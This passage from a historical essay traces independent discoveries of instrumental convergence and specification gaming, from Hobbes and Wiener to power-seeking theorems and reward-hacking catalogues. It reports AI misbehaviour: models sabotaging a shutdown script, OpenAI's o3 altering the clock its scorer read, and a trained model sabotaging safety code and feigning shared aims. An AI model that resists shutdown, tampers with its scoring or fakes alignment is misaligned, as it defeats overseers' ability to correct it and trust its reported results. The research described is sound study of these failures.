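Yudkowsky may not have been the first in his own circle either. In the same document, he described a subgoal overriding the final goal it was meant to serve as one of the failures people asked about most often, and his list of common questions came from years of discussion on mailing lists. So versions of the worry were already circulating, and some of the people who raised it probably put it quite well. Their messages would be the most useful evidence for judging how replaceable he was.

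### Did Omohundro get it from Yudkowsky?

Omohundro and Yudkowsky moved in the same circles. Both spoke at the San Francisco conference in 2007, where Omohundro opened his talk with a passage by the mathematician I. J. Good and remarked that Yudkowsky had already quoted it. A month later the Singularity Institute interviewed Omohundro about self-improving AI, according to his company's website (Self-Aware Systems, 2009). *The Basic AI Drives* ends with thanks to some twenty people, including Yudkowsky, who had discussed the ideas with Omohundro.

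Carl Shulman, also named in those thanks, contributed to the text itself. In the March 2008 talk, Omohundro credited comments from Shulman in particular for several additions to the paper, and named him as the source of one exception, the case about retaliation. On this evidence, Shulman was not the source of the drives, because the September 2007 talk already included all four. The October interview also came too late to be their source. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) later examined how far the drives would lead an AI into conflict with people, so the same circle kept developing the idea.

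There are also signs that Omohundro thought about the question separately. He reached the drives through von Neumann's economics, and he spent much of the 2007 talk on vulnerabilities, which Yudkowsky's section on convergent subgoals doesn't discuss. He also had his own reason to consider the question, because his company was building a self-improving system. His examples were chess robots and a confused bird, while Yudkowsky's were a mathematical problem and a visitor from another star. Omohundro's explanation of why a program would try to survive began with its own shutdown, and he didn't make Yudkowsky's point that a copy or a like-minded stranger could pursue the program's goals just as well.

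This comes to about 0.7 on the scale from the previous section. A letter showing that Omohundro had studied the 2001 document would lower the figure to 0.3 or less. Nothing in his talks suggests that he had, but that is weak evidence, because people often acknowledge conversations without recording what was said in them.

Some people at the time thought the idea had several discoverers. In 2008, commenters argued at length under one of Yudkowsky's blog posts about two other bloggers, Roko and Richard Hollerith. Roko had proposed "universal instrumental values", and Hollerith had proposed "goal system zero", which included making whatever process carries out a goal more secure. A commenter called Tim thought these were the same as Omohundro's drives, and was pleased that several people had converged on one idea.

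The two bloggers did not reach their ideas independently. Yudkowsky's post was about Roko's proposal, Hollerith replied to it, and other commenters quoted the 2001 section on convergent subgoals from memory. Roko had also discussed Omohundro's list on his own blog. Each of the two bloggers gets about 0.3 at most, for doing something different with an idea that their circle already had.

Roko suggested treating the means that are useful for most goals as worth having for their own sake, which turns the warning into a recommendation. Marcello, a commenter, objected that destroying every agent with different goals would also be useful for most goals, and bet that Roko hadn't considered including it. So a person can accept the general claim and still miss the danger.

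### Turing, Good and Minsky

Alan Turing is the most famous proposed forerunner. In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he said that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. In a radio talk the same year, he imagined people keeping the machines in their place by turning off the power at strategic moments. He came close to asking whether a machine would have a reason to stop them, but he doesn't seem to have asked it. He expected machines to take over because of their ability and said nothing about what they would want, so a contemporary reader could not have got instrumental convergence from either talk.

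Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, so it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Omohundro and Yudkowsky both knew the passage, and Omohundro left out the condition when he quoted it. Good gave no reason why a machine might not be docile. He raised a question that others later answered, so his work is part of their shared background, as Malthus's was for Darwin and Wallace.

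Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, came much closer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, citing a 2010 textbook, report his suggestion that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might use up the Earth to build supercomputers. In this one imagined case, a harmless goal leads to ruinous resource use. A reader could easily generalize from it, but the suggestion as reported doesn't include the general claim.

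Yudkowsky's document contains the same scenario, which he called the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe, except that his AI uses the whole solar system while Minsky's uses the Earth. The passages that describe it don't mention Minsky.

Two people could independently think of a machine that seeks more computing power, but they would be less likely to choose the same unsolved problem for it to work on, because there are plenty of hard problems. The shared detail therefore suggests that the example passed from one to the other, perhaps in conversation and through several other people. It is hard to tell which way it passed without a date for Minsky's remark, and a 2010 textbook doesn't give one. If Minsky came first, Yudkowsky gets about 0.3 for the example, though the general claim he made alongside it could still be his own.

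### The same claim about people

Outside AI, the idea is centuries old. In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes defined power as a person's present means to obtain some future good. People want different things, he wrote, but they share a restless desire for "power after power", because nobody can be sure of keeping the means to live well without getting more. Since they need the same means, they come into conflict even when none of them set out to harm the others.

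This is instrumental convergence, and Hobbes even describes a version of the danger. But he was writing about human beings, who fear death and enjoy glory whether or not doing so helps them with anything else. The AI writers had to see that the argument still works without the fear and the glory. That is a real step. People had been reading Hobbes for three and a half centuries, and some of them had been thinking about intelligent machines for the last fifty years of that time, before anyone is known to have taken the step in print.

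The American philosopher John Rawls made a calmer version of the claim in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He needed a way to compare how well off people are when they have different plans for their lives, so he proposed "primary goods", such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, which a rational person would want whatever else they wanted. This claim is also general and about human beings. Rawls knew Hobbes's work well, but he reached his list from a problem about fair shares, so 0.7 seems about right.

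A much closer candidate came from research on artificial life. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced a measure called empowerment, the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can pass to its own later sensor readings. Formally, it is the maximum of the mutual information I(A; S) over all the ways of choosing actions, where A stands for the actions and S for what the agent senses afterwards.

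When each action has a certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. Suppose a robot on a grid can move in four directions or stay where it is. In the open it can reach five squares, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it can reach only three squares and its empowerment is about 1.6 bits. A switched-off robot ends up in the same state whatever signal goes to its motors, so its empowerment is zero.

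An agent that tries to keep this number high will stay out of corners and avoid getting switched off, even if it has no particular task. That appealed to the three researchers, who wanted one general-purpose drive to replace goals that engineers had to design case by case. They called one of their 2005 papers *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They came very close to the general claim two years before Omohundro, using information theory and examples from animals. They presented the drive as something to build, though, and didn't warn about it. Since their starting point and vocabulary were so different from Yudkowsky's, a weight of 1 seems fair.

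This arrival is good evidence that other fields could have reached the general claim, but weaker evidence that they could have reached the warning. A roboticist who sees a robot's tendency to keep its options open as a useful feature may improve it for years before asking what happens when those options conflict with ours.

### From argument to theorem

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model of Omohundro's claim about resources. They divided a universe into regions where an agent can take actions that use up or produce resources. The agent's total utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions, and it is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes its utility.

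Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent cares only about paper clips on Mars and is indifferent to a meadow on Earth. Covering the meadow with solar panels takes 10 units of energy and later returns 30. If the agent has 10 idle units, it can add the panels to any plan that leaves the meadow alone without losing anything on Mars. If the 20 extra units make a better action on Mars possible, the agent will strictly prefer the panels. The meadow is safe only if the agent's utility function gives it value, and the two researchers showed that even this does not always protect it.

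Benson-Tilsen and Soares admitted that their theorems are mathematically easy and would seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The theorems make the argument's assumptions explicit, in particular that an agent gives up little by taking the resources. In the same model, an agent trades with others only while trade brings in more than taking by force.

Alexander Turner, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah and two co-authors went further in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They studied finite worlds in which an agent moves from state to state and collects a reward in each, and asked which actions would be best for most reward functions. Suppose that only the final state matters, and that one action switches the agent off, leading to a single final state, while another keeps it running and lets it choose among three others. Any four different rewards can be assigned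 to these four final states in 24 ways. The highest reward falls on the "off" state in 6 of them and on one of the others in 18, so staying on is the best action in three quarters of the arrangements, whatever the four rewards are.

Turner and his co-authors proved a general version. If the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, then the action with more options is optimal for at least half of the rearrangements of every reward function. They also defined power as, roughly, the average reward an agent could get from a state across many possible goals. In many such worlds, they showed, the best policies tend to move towards states with more power. The result applies to agents that already act optimally in a world they know. It does not show which reward functions people will choose or what goals a trained system will end up with.

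The theorem was new support for an existing claim. Turner and his co-authors cited Omohundro and Bostrom for the hypothesis, and repeated Minsky's Riemann example from the textbook. Both papers therefore get 0 for the general claim. They would count for a great deal in a history of the claim's proofs, which has different originators.

### Many arrivals and one disputed inference

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the claim with decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice. He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia and drew her desires at random from all those she could have. He then asked whether some choices would still be more likely than chance, which is one in five when there are five options.

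Gallow found three such biases: Sia would tend to choose options that leave less to chance, keep her desires as they are, and give her more choices later. He found no general bias towards surviving, becoming more intelligent, improving technology or acquiring resources, which make up the rest of Bostrom's list. He concluded that the biases support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

Much of the dispute is about one inference. Bostrom defined the convergent means as things that would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goals if it had them, and inferred that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Gallow objected that usefulness isn't enough. Being a billionaire would help him with his projects, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the odds of failure. If Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk as fast as possible,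 stopping to gather resources would just slow the delivery.

A defender of Bostrom can reply that a superintelligence could get resources at little cost. Gallow answered that a cost is something an agent doesn't want to bear, so calling the costs low already assumes something about its desires. That seems too quick as a general answer.

Every agent has limited time and energy, though, and one that is better at getting things will usually use less of both, so the defender is still partly right.

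Gallow's third bias fits the theorem that Turner and his co-authors proved, but people still dispute whether having more choices later amounts to surviving or gaining power. The world carries on after a machine shuts down, and the machine may have desires about what happens then. Suppose that shutdown could lead to three states of the world that the agent can tell apart, and staying on to only one. Of the 24 ways the agent could rank these four states, 18 put a shutdown state first. A running system can usually bring about more than a stopped one, so most realistic decisions probably favour survival, but somebody has to show that for the decision in question.

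If the inference has a gap, the number of people who accepted it doesn't fix the gap. Bostrom got the inference from Omohundro, and most later writers got it from one or both of them. Even the independent discoveries are less reassuring than they look, because Hobbes reached the idea by watching human beings. One critic in the 2008 comment thread had a similar suspicion, writing that Omohundro's drives were essentially human and that human assumptions had entered through economics.

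People have also started from the idea that some means are useful for most goals and reached the opposite conclusion. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite Mark Waser, who argued in 2008 that cooperation and trade are among those means, so intelligent systems would have to become ethical. J. Storrs Hall had argued something similar in 2007. Shulman took a position in between, arguing that an AI that might lose a fight has less reason to start one, so its choice depends on how much it expects to gain from cooperating.

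Recent experiments on language models provide evidence about whether the claim is true, but they are not rediscoveries of it. In 2025, for example, Palisade Research gave models a series of simple problems, warned them that the computer was about to shut down, and found that some models sabotaged the shutdown script. The researchers built the test because other people had predicted this behaviour. It would have been a rediscovery if an engineer who had never heard of the idea had noticed a program blocking its own shutdown and worked out why.

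The models cannot count as discoverers either. A model whose output explains that it must keep running to finish its task would have an independence weight of 0, because it was trained on human writing that includes Omohundro's argument, many discussions of it and a good deal of science fiction.

### The arrivals

Each arrival's weight in the table is the lowest it gets when compared with each earlier arrival. Weights apply to the general claim unless otherwise noted. Turing and Good get no weight because they did not state the claim.

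Only Omohundro and Yudkowsky have any weight as sources of the level 3 warning about machines. If we remove Omohundro, Yudkowsky's statement from six years earlier remains. If we remove Yudkowsky, the only known replacement is Omohundro, with a weight of 0.7. If we remove both, nobody else on the list supplies the warning independently, and the closest remaining idea is Minsky's example.

| Arrival | Date | Level reached | Independence weight |
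|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | 1651 | 2 and 3, about people only | 1 |
| Turing | 1951 | None: expects machines to take control, without the general claim | None |
| Good | 1965 | None: raises the question of control | None |
| Rawls | 1971 | 2, about people only | 0.7 |
| Minsky | Unknown, in a textbook by 2010 | 1, as an imagined case | Unsettled: shares his example with Yudkowsky |
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | 2 and 3, with the name "convergent subgoals" | 0.7, since mailing lists were already discussing similar worries |
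| Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv | 2005 | Close to 2, with no warning | 1 |
| Omohundro | 2007, in print 2008 | 2 and 3, with the name "basic AI drives" | 0.7 |
| Roko and Hollerith | By 2008 | 2 | 0.3 each at most |
| Bostrom | 2012 | 2 and 3, with the name "instrumental convergence" | 0 |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | 2016 | 2 and 3, in a formal model | 0 |
| Turner and co-authors | 2021 | 2, as a theorem | 0 |

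## Specification gaming: many discoveries of one failure

Specification gaming has dozens of known independent discoverers, while instrumental convergence has only a handful. Most of the people who discovered specification gaming had no interest in AI safety. They wanted to breed a simulated animal or teach a program to ride a bicycle, and the program scored well without doing what they had in mind. On the four-level scale, they contributed observed instances (level 1). The general claim and the argument that specification gaming is dangerous came partly from other people, and the argument is much rarer than the claim.

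### Creatures that fell over, and a bicycle that went in circles

In the early 1990s Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, bred simulated animals made of blocks. His program generated about 300 random bodies with simple control networks, scored each one, kept the best fifth and filled the next generation with altered copies of the survivors. To evolve walking, he scored each creature on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would grow legs, or perhaps wriggle like snakes. Instead the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, which briefly gave them a high speed, and some added a somersault to keep moving. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle on the ground before the scoring began.

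In 1994 Sims published two sentences about the falling creatures. He also wrote that evolving creatures would "inevitably" find and exploit any bug that let energy leak into the simulation, and that this was a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator. That was already a general claim, though it covered only simulated physics. His web page about the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, has a reel of outtakes showing "unexpected methods of cheating". *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives a fuller account of the falling creatures and collects dozens of such episodes.

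Peter Krcah built on Sims's work and had much the same problem. He wanted creatures that jumped, so he scored them on how high their centre of gravity rose, but some grew into static towers. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, and some creatures appeared to jump almost ten times better than before. When he watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long pole that kicked its foot off the ground and toppled over, swinging the foot high into the air. Krcah knew of Sims's creatures, but his own still exploited a loophole because the fix for one scoring rule did not carry over to another.

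Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into the same failure with a different method, reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Their program had to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. To help it learn, they used shaping, an idea from behavioural psychology that means rewarding steps in the right direction. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They saw at once that their reward function was rewarding this behaviour.

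Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give a small version of the problem. Suppose each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the trainer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A move forward then earns 2 points and a move back loses 1. Going forward and back gains 1 point and leaves the bicycle where it was, so with no time limit it can collect more than 100 points without reaching the goal.

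Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe to add. They attached a number Φ, called a potential, to each situation, and set the bonus for moving from situation s to situation s′ by action a at

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the rate at which the agent discounts later rewards. In the small example, with no discounting, the potential rises by 3 with each move towards the goal. A move back therefore loses the 3 points that the move forward gained, and a round trip costs 2 points, as it did before the trainer interfered. Ng and colleagues proved that bonuses of this form never change which behaviour is best.

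The proof assumes that the original reward was right, so it would not have helped Sims, whose basic measure of walking was wrong. But it shows how quickly researchers moved from a single example to a general account. A year after the bicycle paper, Ng and colleagues wrote of "well-known 'bugs'" in reward shaping. Stuart Russell, one of those colleagues, later became a prominent writer on the risks of AI, so at least one person contributed to both the engineering and the safety literature.

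### Stories that nobody published

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to the mailing lists of researchers who evolve programs and simulated organisms. They received 90 submissions and printed 32 anecdotes from the work of more than 50 researchers. Some describe surprising but legitimate solutions, or resemblances to biology. The rest include more than fifteen separate cases of specification gaming from about a dozen teams. The table lists a few of these cases.

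| Who and when | What earned a high score | What the program did | What the researchers did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldt, 1997 | Braking a landing aircraft with little mechanical stress | Created a force so large that the stored number rolled over to zero | Developed theories about using evolution to test software |
| Schoenauer and colleagues, 1999 | Matching echoes from underground explosions | Produced chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks | Asked an expert, who rejected them |
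| Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010 | Output that matched target files | Deleted the target files | Changed the scoring |
| Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015 | Eating food and avoiding poison | Ignored both and ate every second item, because the two always alternated | Put the items in random order |
| A University of Freiburg team, 2018 | Points in the Atari game Q*bert | Used an unknown bug to collect nearly a million points, against a previous record of about 24,000 | Reported the bug, which surprised the game's original developers |

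In most cases the researchers treated the behaviour as a nuisance, patched the scoring and carried on. William Punch's team was helping physicists search for a new low-energy carbon structure by evolving arrangements of atoms, and the team's program put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists objected that this violated the laws of physics, and the team replied that the physicists' model had allowed it. The physicists corrected the model, the program found another impossible arrangement, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

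Charles Ofria's case looks more ominous in hindsight. He was studying digital organisms that copied themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. His system tested each mutant in isolation and eliminated it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. When Ofria made the test inputs match the normal ones, organisms evolved that did the rewarded tasks only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance. He finally had to track each family's copying rate in its ordinary environment.

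Engineers who evolve programs usually hear such stories by word of mouth, so these researchers were not isolated from one another. This contact hardly matters at level 1, because Ofria's organisms would have passed his test whether or not he had heard of Sims. Nearly all the observed instances therefore get a weight of 1.

The anecdotes also show that counting publications can miss many rediscoveries. Lehman and colleagues wrote that experienced researchers in their field all knew about this behaviour, yet it was "nowhere to be found in the academic literature". They gave three reasons. Surprise seemed too subjective for a scientific paper, the episodes usually had nothing to do with the question under study, and journals expect authors to report only the final successful experiments. Unlike Merton's forestalled discoveries, which never happened because somebody published first, these discoveries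 were made repeatedly but left almost no record. Someone who searched the journals in 2010 might have concluded that only a few people had noticed an oddity.

The collection itself also looks largely independent of AI safety. Lehman and colleagues traced it to a suggestion Elizabeth Ostrowski made in Michigan State University's Digital Evolution lab more than a decade earlier, well before the safety papers of 2016. Their interpretation of the stories was influenced more by those papers, as their references show.

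### The same rule in management, social policy and banking

Outside computing, three people wrote down the general claim within about two years. In 1975 the American management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. One of his examples was the university, which hopes professors will teach well but rewards them mostly for research. The same year Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, argued that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. He was thinking of the relation between the money supply and the rest of the economy, which central banks hoped to use to set policy. In 1976 the American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more they will corrupt it.

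They worked in different fields, on different problems, and used none of one another's vocabulary, so a weight of 1 for each seems fair. Perhaps the timing reflects the spread of numerical targets through governments and large organisations after the war, which gave many people the same experience at about the same time. If so, somebody else would soon have stated the rule. Biologists who breed proteins in the laboratory have a version too. According to Lehman and colleagues, the first rule of that field is "you get what you select for".

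Lehman and colleagues cite a 1979 printing of Campbell and a 1984 printing of Goodhart, so dating the ideas from those references would place Campbell's three years too late and Goodhart's nine years too late.

Like Hobbes's claim about power, these claims are about people. A professor who neglects her students knows what the university wants but has her own reasons for doing something else. Sims's creatures had no such reasons, because his program simply kept whatever scored highest, and falling over was easier to find than walking. To get from Kerr to specification gaming, someone has to see that the failure requires only a strong search for high scores, not selfishness or even understanding. This step is much smaller than the one from Hobbes to Omohundro, and many people who had never read Kerr took it after watching their programs. Sims had taken it, for simulated physics, by 1994.

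Later, the machine versions of the claim did borrow from the human ones. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Dario Amodei wrote with five colleagues, lists Goodhart's law as one source of reward hacking, its name for the failure in systems that learn from rewards. The paper also cites work on genetic algorithms, including an experiment in which a circuit meant to keep time evolved into a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. The paper therefore gets about 0.3 for the general claim.

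### Wiener and the machine that cannot be stopped in time

The level 3 argument is older than any of these experiments. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote in *Science* about the consequences of automation. He pointed out that a machine can act so fast and irrevocably that people may not know enough to interfere before it has finished. If we use such a machine, he wrote, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want.

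His evidence came partly from folk tales in which magic grants a wish literally, and partly from Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which had learned to play better than Samuel. His worst case was a machine that plans for nuclear war. If the rules for winning its practice games differ from what a country wants, the machine could find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country.

Wiener's 1960 article explained that specification gaming would happen because the machine pursues the purpose as written, and that a faster and better machine makes it more dangerous because people lose the chance to correct it. The article easily passes the check against reading a modern idea into an old text, since a reader in 1960 could have got the claim straight from the page. The tales alone would not pass. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) begins with King Midas, whose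 food turned to gold because he had asked that everything he touched should do so. The myth is a good illustration, but it gives no reason to expect the same from machines.

Samuel replied in *Science* later that year. He argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer supplied. That is true of the checkers program, but it does not answer Wiener, who was worried that a programmer might write down the wrong intention and the machine would follow it. Their exchange shows that an able computer scientist could build a learning program, read the warning and still think the problem lay elsewhere.

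### Who supplied the safety lists

The boat race is probably the best-known example in AI safety. In December 2016 Amodei and Jack Clark, both then at OpenAI, described a program they had trained on CoastRunners, a racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and Amodei and Clark assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. Its boat kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but it still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

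The boat race was independent of earlier work as an observation, because the program would have driven in circles regardless of what its trainers had read. But Amodei had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* six months earlier. The paper argued that such a wide spread of cases "suggests that reward hacking may be a deep and general problem" and predicted that it would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. The boat race therefore confirms a claim he had already made, so it is not a second discovery and does not add to the count at level 2.

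The later collections drew on one another. Lehman and colleagues connected their anecdotes to AI safety by citing *Concrete Problems* and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, posted a master list online that combined the Lehman collection with others by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan. In November 2018 *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a DeepMind research plan, cited both the boat race and the Lehman paper. Its lead author, Jan Leike, later co-wrote the 2020 article that begins with Midas, along with Krakovna and seven others.

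The lists overlap, so they are not independent evidence. The same Q*bert bug, for example, appears in both Lehman's paper and Krakovna's list. From 2016 onwards, nearly all the safety writing on the subject comes from one network of researchers, so its general claim should count as one discovery.

Many of the events behind the lists are independent, though, and Krakovna's list changed how often people reported them. It began with 30 examples, and readers soon contributed 20 more through an online form. According to a comment in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a forum thread about the list, a burst of attention brought in a number of new submissions. Someone who submits a case because the list taught her what to look for has observed the case herself but taken the generalisation from the list. The number of submissions per year therefore mostly measures how well known the list is, and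 would be a poor basis for a rediscovery rate.

Krakovna later estimated that the list had taken her about ten hours, because other people had done the hard work of finding and summarising the examples. She thought it had caught on because it was fun to read and kept the examples in a standard form. People who hear about one case tend to say that the designer should just close that loophole, but this sounds much less convincing after fifty cases. One user said that he used to invent examples in conversation, confident that they were typical but unable to say that they had really happened. Another reader found the idea so obvious that it was hard to see why anyone needed convincing, as we would expect if many people had already found it for themselves.

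The list also helped Krakovna distinguish reward gaming from reward tampering. In reward gaming, the designers gave a high reward to behaviour they didn't want, as with the boat race. In reward tampering, the system interferes with the process that calculates the reward. She put the Q*bert bug under tampering, and noted that nobody yet had a real example of an agent gaining control of the channel that delivers its reward. The program that deleted its own target files in 2010 arguably came close, since it destroyed the answers its output was scored against.

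People also came up with names for the failure independently. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* notes that other writers called it reward corruption, Lehman and colleagues wrote of misspecified fitness functions, and Bostrom's book uses "perverse instantiation". If Krakovna had not settled on "specification gaming", one of these names would have worked.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formalised the general claim in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward (the one that the designers write down) unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Suppose the true reward gives a cleaning robot 1 point for each minute of sweeping and none for covering its camera, while the proxy gives 1 point for a minute of sweeping and 1.1 for a minute with the camera covered. Moving a minute from sweeping to covering the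 camera raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so this proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues showed that if the agent can choose any mixture of behaviours, a proxy that ranks those mixtures differently from the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant and so gives the agent no guidance.

The mathematical reason is that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. If two such sums weigh these frequencies differently, some change in the frequencies will raise one sum and lower the other. The theorem doesn't show whether a particular agent will find that change, or how much harm it would do. Like the theorem on power by Turner and his co-authors, it gives a known claim a firmer basis, and its independence weight is 0.

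### Who saw the danger

The researchers who saw the most cases of specification gaming mostly did not warn that much more capable systems would do the same thing with terrible results. Sims found his creatures' tricks amusing, and Feldt found his own cases useful for testing software. Lehman and colleagues advised careful supervision where safety is critical and told researchers to adopt an "adversarial mindset" towards their own scoring rules, but they had read the safety literature by then. In about 25 years of evolved creatures and circuits exploiting flaws in their scoring rules, nobody in the field is known to have made that warning in print without the help of that literature.

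The researchers had little reason to see a wider danger. A simulated creature that falls over wastes an afternoon, and the next version of the scoring usually fixes it. To see the danger, they would have had to imagine a system that nobody could fix in time, and nothing in the experiments suggested one, except perhaps Ofria's organisms.

That leaves Wiener and the circle around Yudkowsky and Bostrom as the independent sources for level 3. Yudkowsky's Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe of 2001 is a case of specification gaming as well as instrumental convergence, because the goal as written, a proof, leaves out everything else people care about. Wiener's article was famous, and Yudkowsky could easily have encountered the argument secondhand, so 0.7 seems right for him. Bostrom knew Yudkowsky's work and gets close to 0. Amodei and his co-authors, and most later writers, had access to this literature.

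*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) applies the argument to current methods. A system rewarded for making money on the stock market might earn the most through illegal manipulation, and one rewarded for new scientific findings might do best by falsifying data. Both examples are hypothetical, but the harm would fall on people outside the experiment and would be hard for human supervisors to detect. The paper is a clear statement of level 3 and builds on earlier ones.

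### Language models would have made the discovery unavoidable

By 2020 the failure had appeared in language models. Developers had begun to train them with a reward model, which learns to predict what human raters would like. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites experiments in which models trained this way produced text that the reward model scored very highly but human raters scored badly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a milder example, in which a model writes long explanations because its reward model treats length as a sign of quality. The survey calls reward hacking a "practical daily issue" for engineers and recommends that they record the real measures of success separately from the reward.

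Coding made this failure much harder to miss. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, reported that recent models from leading developers were reward hacking in its tests. When asked to make a program run faster, OpenAI's o3 sometimes changed the clock that the scoring code read, so that a slow program appeared fast. This tampers with the process that calculates the score, much like the deletion of the target files fifteen years earlier. METR caught o3 hacking in about 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks where the model could see the scoring code, compared with under 1% on a broader set of tasks.

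In November 2025 Anthropic published a study in which researchers let a model learn to cheat on the kind of coding tasks that the company uses in real training. The model then misbehaved in ways it had not been trained to, such as sabotaging code for safety research and pretending to share its trainers' aims. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The finding that cheating could lead to other misbehaviour was new, because the general claim about specification gaming had covered only the cheating. The old anecdotes about evolved creatures could not have shown this, since those creatures had no other conduct that cheating could affect.

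A year after its first report, METR could hardly measure a model without deciding how to treat cheating. In June 2026 it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. By this point developers, their customers and anyone comparing models would have found specification gaming even if nobody had written about it before.

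Researchers at METR and Anthropic knew what they were looking for, so their findings don't count as rediscoveries. But a programmer who asks for working code and finds that the assistant has rewritten the tests can tell something is wrong without any theory. Without the safety literature, such programmers would have found the failure by 2025 at the latest.

### How much warning there was

Naming specification gaming gave almost no lead time on individual cases, since engineers had been finding them at least since Sims and would have found the boat race in 2016 without the label. For the general claim about learning systems, lead time can be counted from *Concrete Problems* in June 2016, about four years before the language-model results of 2020 and nine before METR's first report.

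*Concrete Problems* deserves credit for only part of the nine years. Lehman's collection appeared 21 months later, in March 2018, and its organisers had thought of it long before. Even without the safety papers, then, the field would probably have had a published catalogue of cases by 2018, along with the lesson that scoring rules fail in this way. By that estimate, *Concrete Problems* brought the general claim forward by about 21 months at most. The estimate is probably too low, because machine learning researchers paid attention to a paper from Google and OpenAI and might have ignored one about digital organisms.

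The warning at level 3 had the longest lead, 65 years if one starts with Wiener and 24 if one starts with Yudkowsky. Its originators were also the hardest to replace. Outside Wiener and the safety circle, we know of no independent statement of the danger before the language models of the 2020s, when the people harmed by the cheating could have begun to work it out for themselves.

Researchers used some of this time to study the problem. In 2018, before learned rewards became the standard way of training language models, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* said that reward gaming was possibly the approach's greatest weakness and that nobody knew whether it could be overcome in practice. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which tests ideas from criminology on language models, lists the work that followed: a formal definition, measurements of how the problem grows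 as systems optimise harder, and a benchmark whose coding tests contradict the written instructions, so that a model can pass them all only by breaking a rule. It also says the field still has no theory of when and why models cheat.

There is much less evidence that the time went into prevention. Developers knew in 2018 that the method they were about to adopt had this weakness, adopted it anyway, and were still releasing models that cheated on their tests in 2025. The problem may be hard, as the theorem by Skalse and colleagues suggests. But the usual response to each new case was to close that loophole and move on, as Sims did in 1994. Whether any outcome would have been worse without the early writers is a separate question, which also applies to instrumental convergence.

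## Technical ideas found twice, and ideas apparently found once

An engineer who keeps seeing programs satisfy written objectives in unintended ways may decide to let the program learn from people's judgements instead. Several groups had this idea, and a version of it now shapes most chatbots. Technical ideas like this one are easier to trace than arguments about future machines, because researchers publish them in dated papers with reference lists. It is harder to tell how much two papers with similar dates drew on a common source.

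### Learning from human judgements

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, described a system called TAMER. A person watches a program at work and signals approval or disapproval, for instance by pressing a button. The program learns to predict how much the person would approve of each possible action, and takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Knox and Stone wanted to reduce trial and error, which can be dangerous when, for example, a self-driving car is learning to drive. They also wanted people who cannot program to be able to teach a machine.

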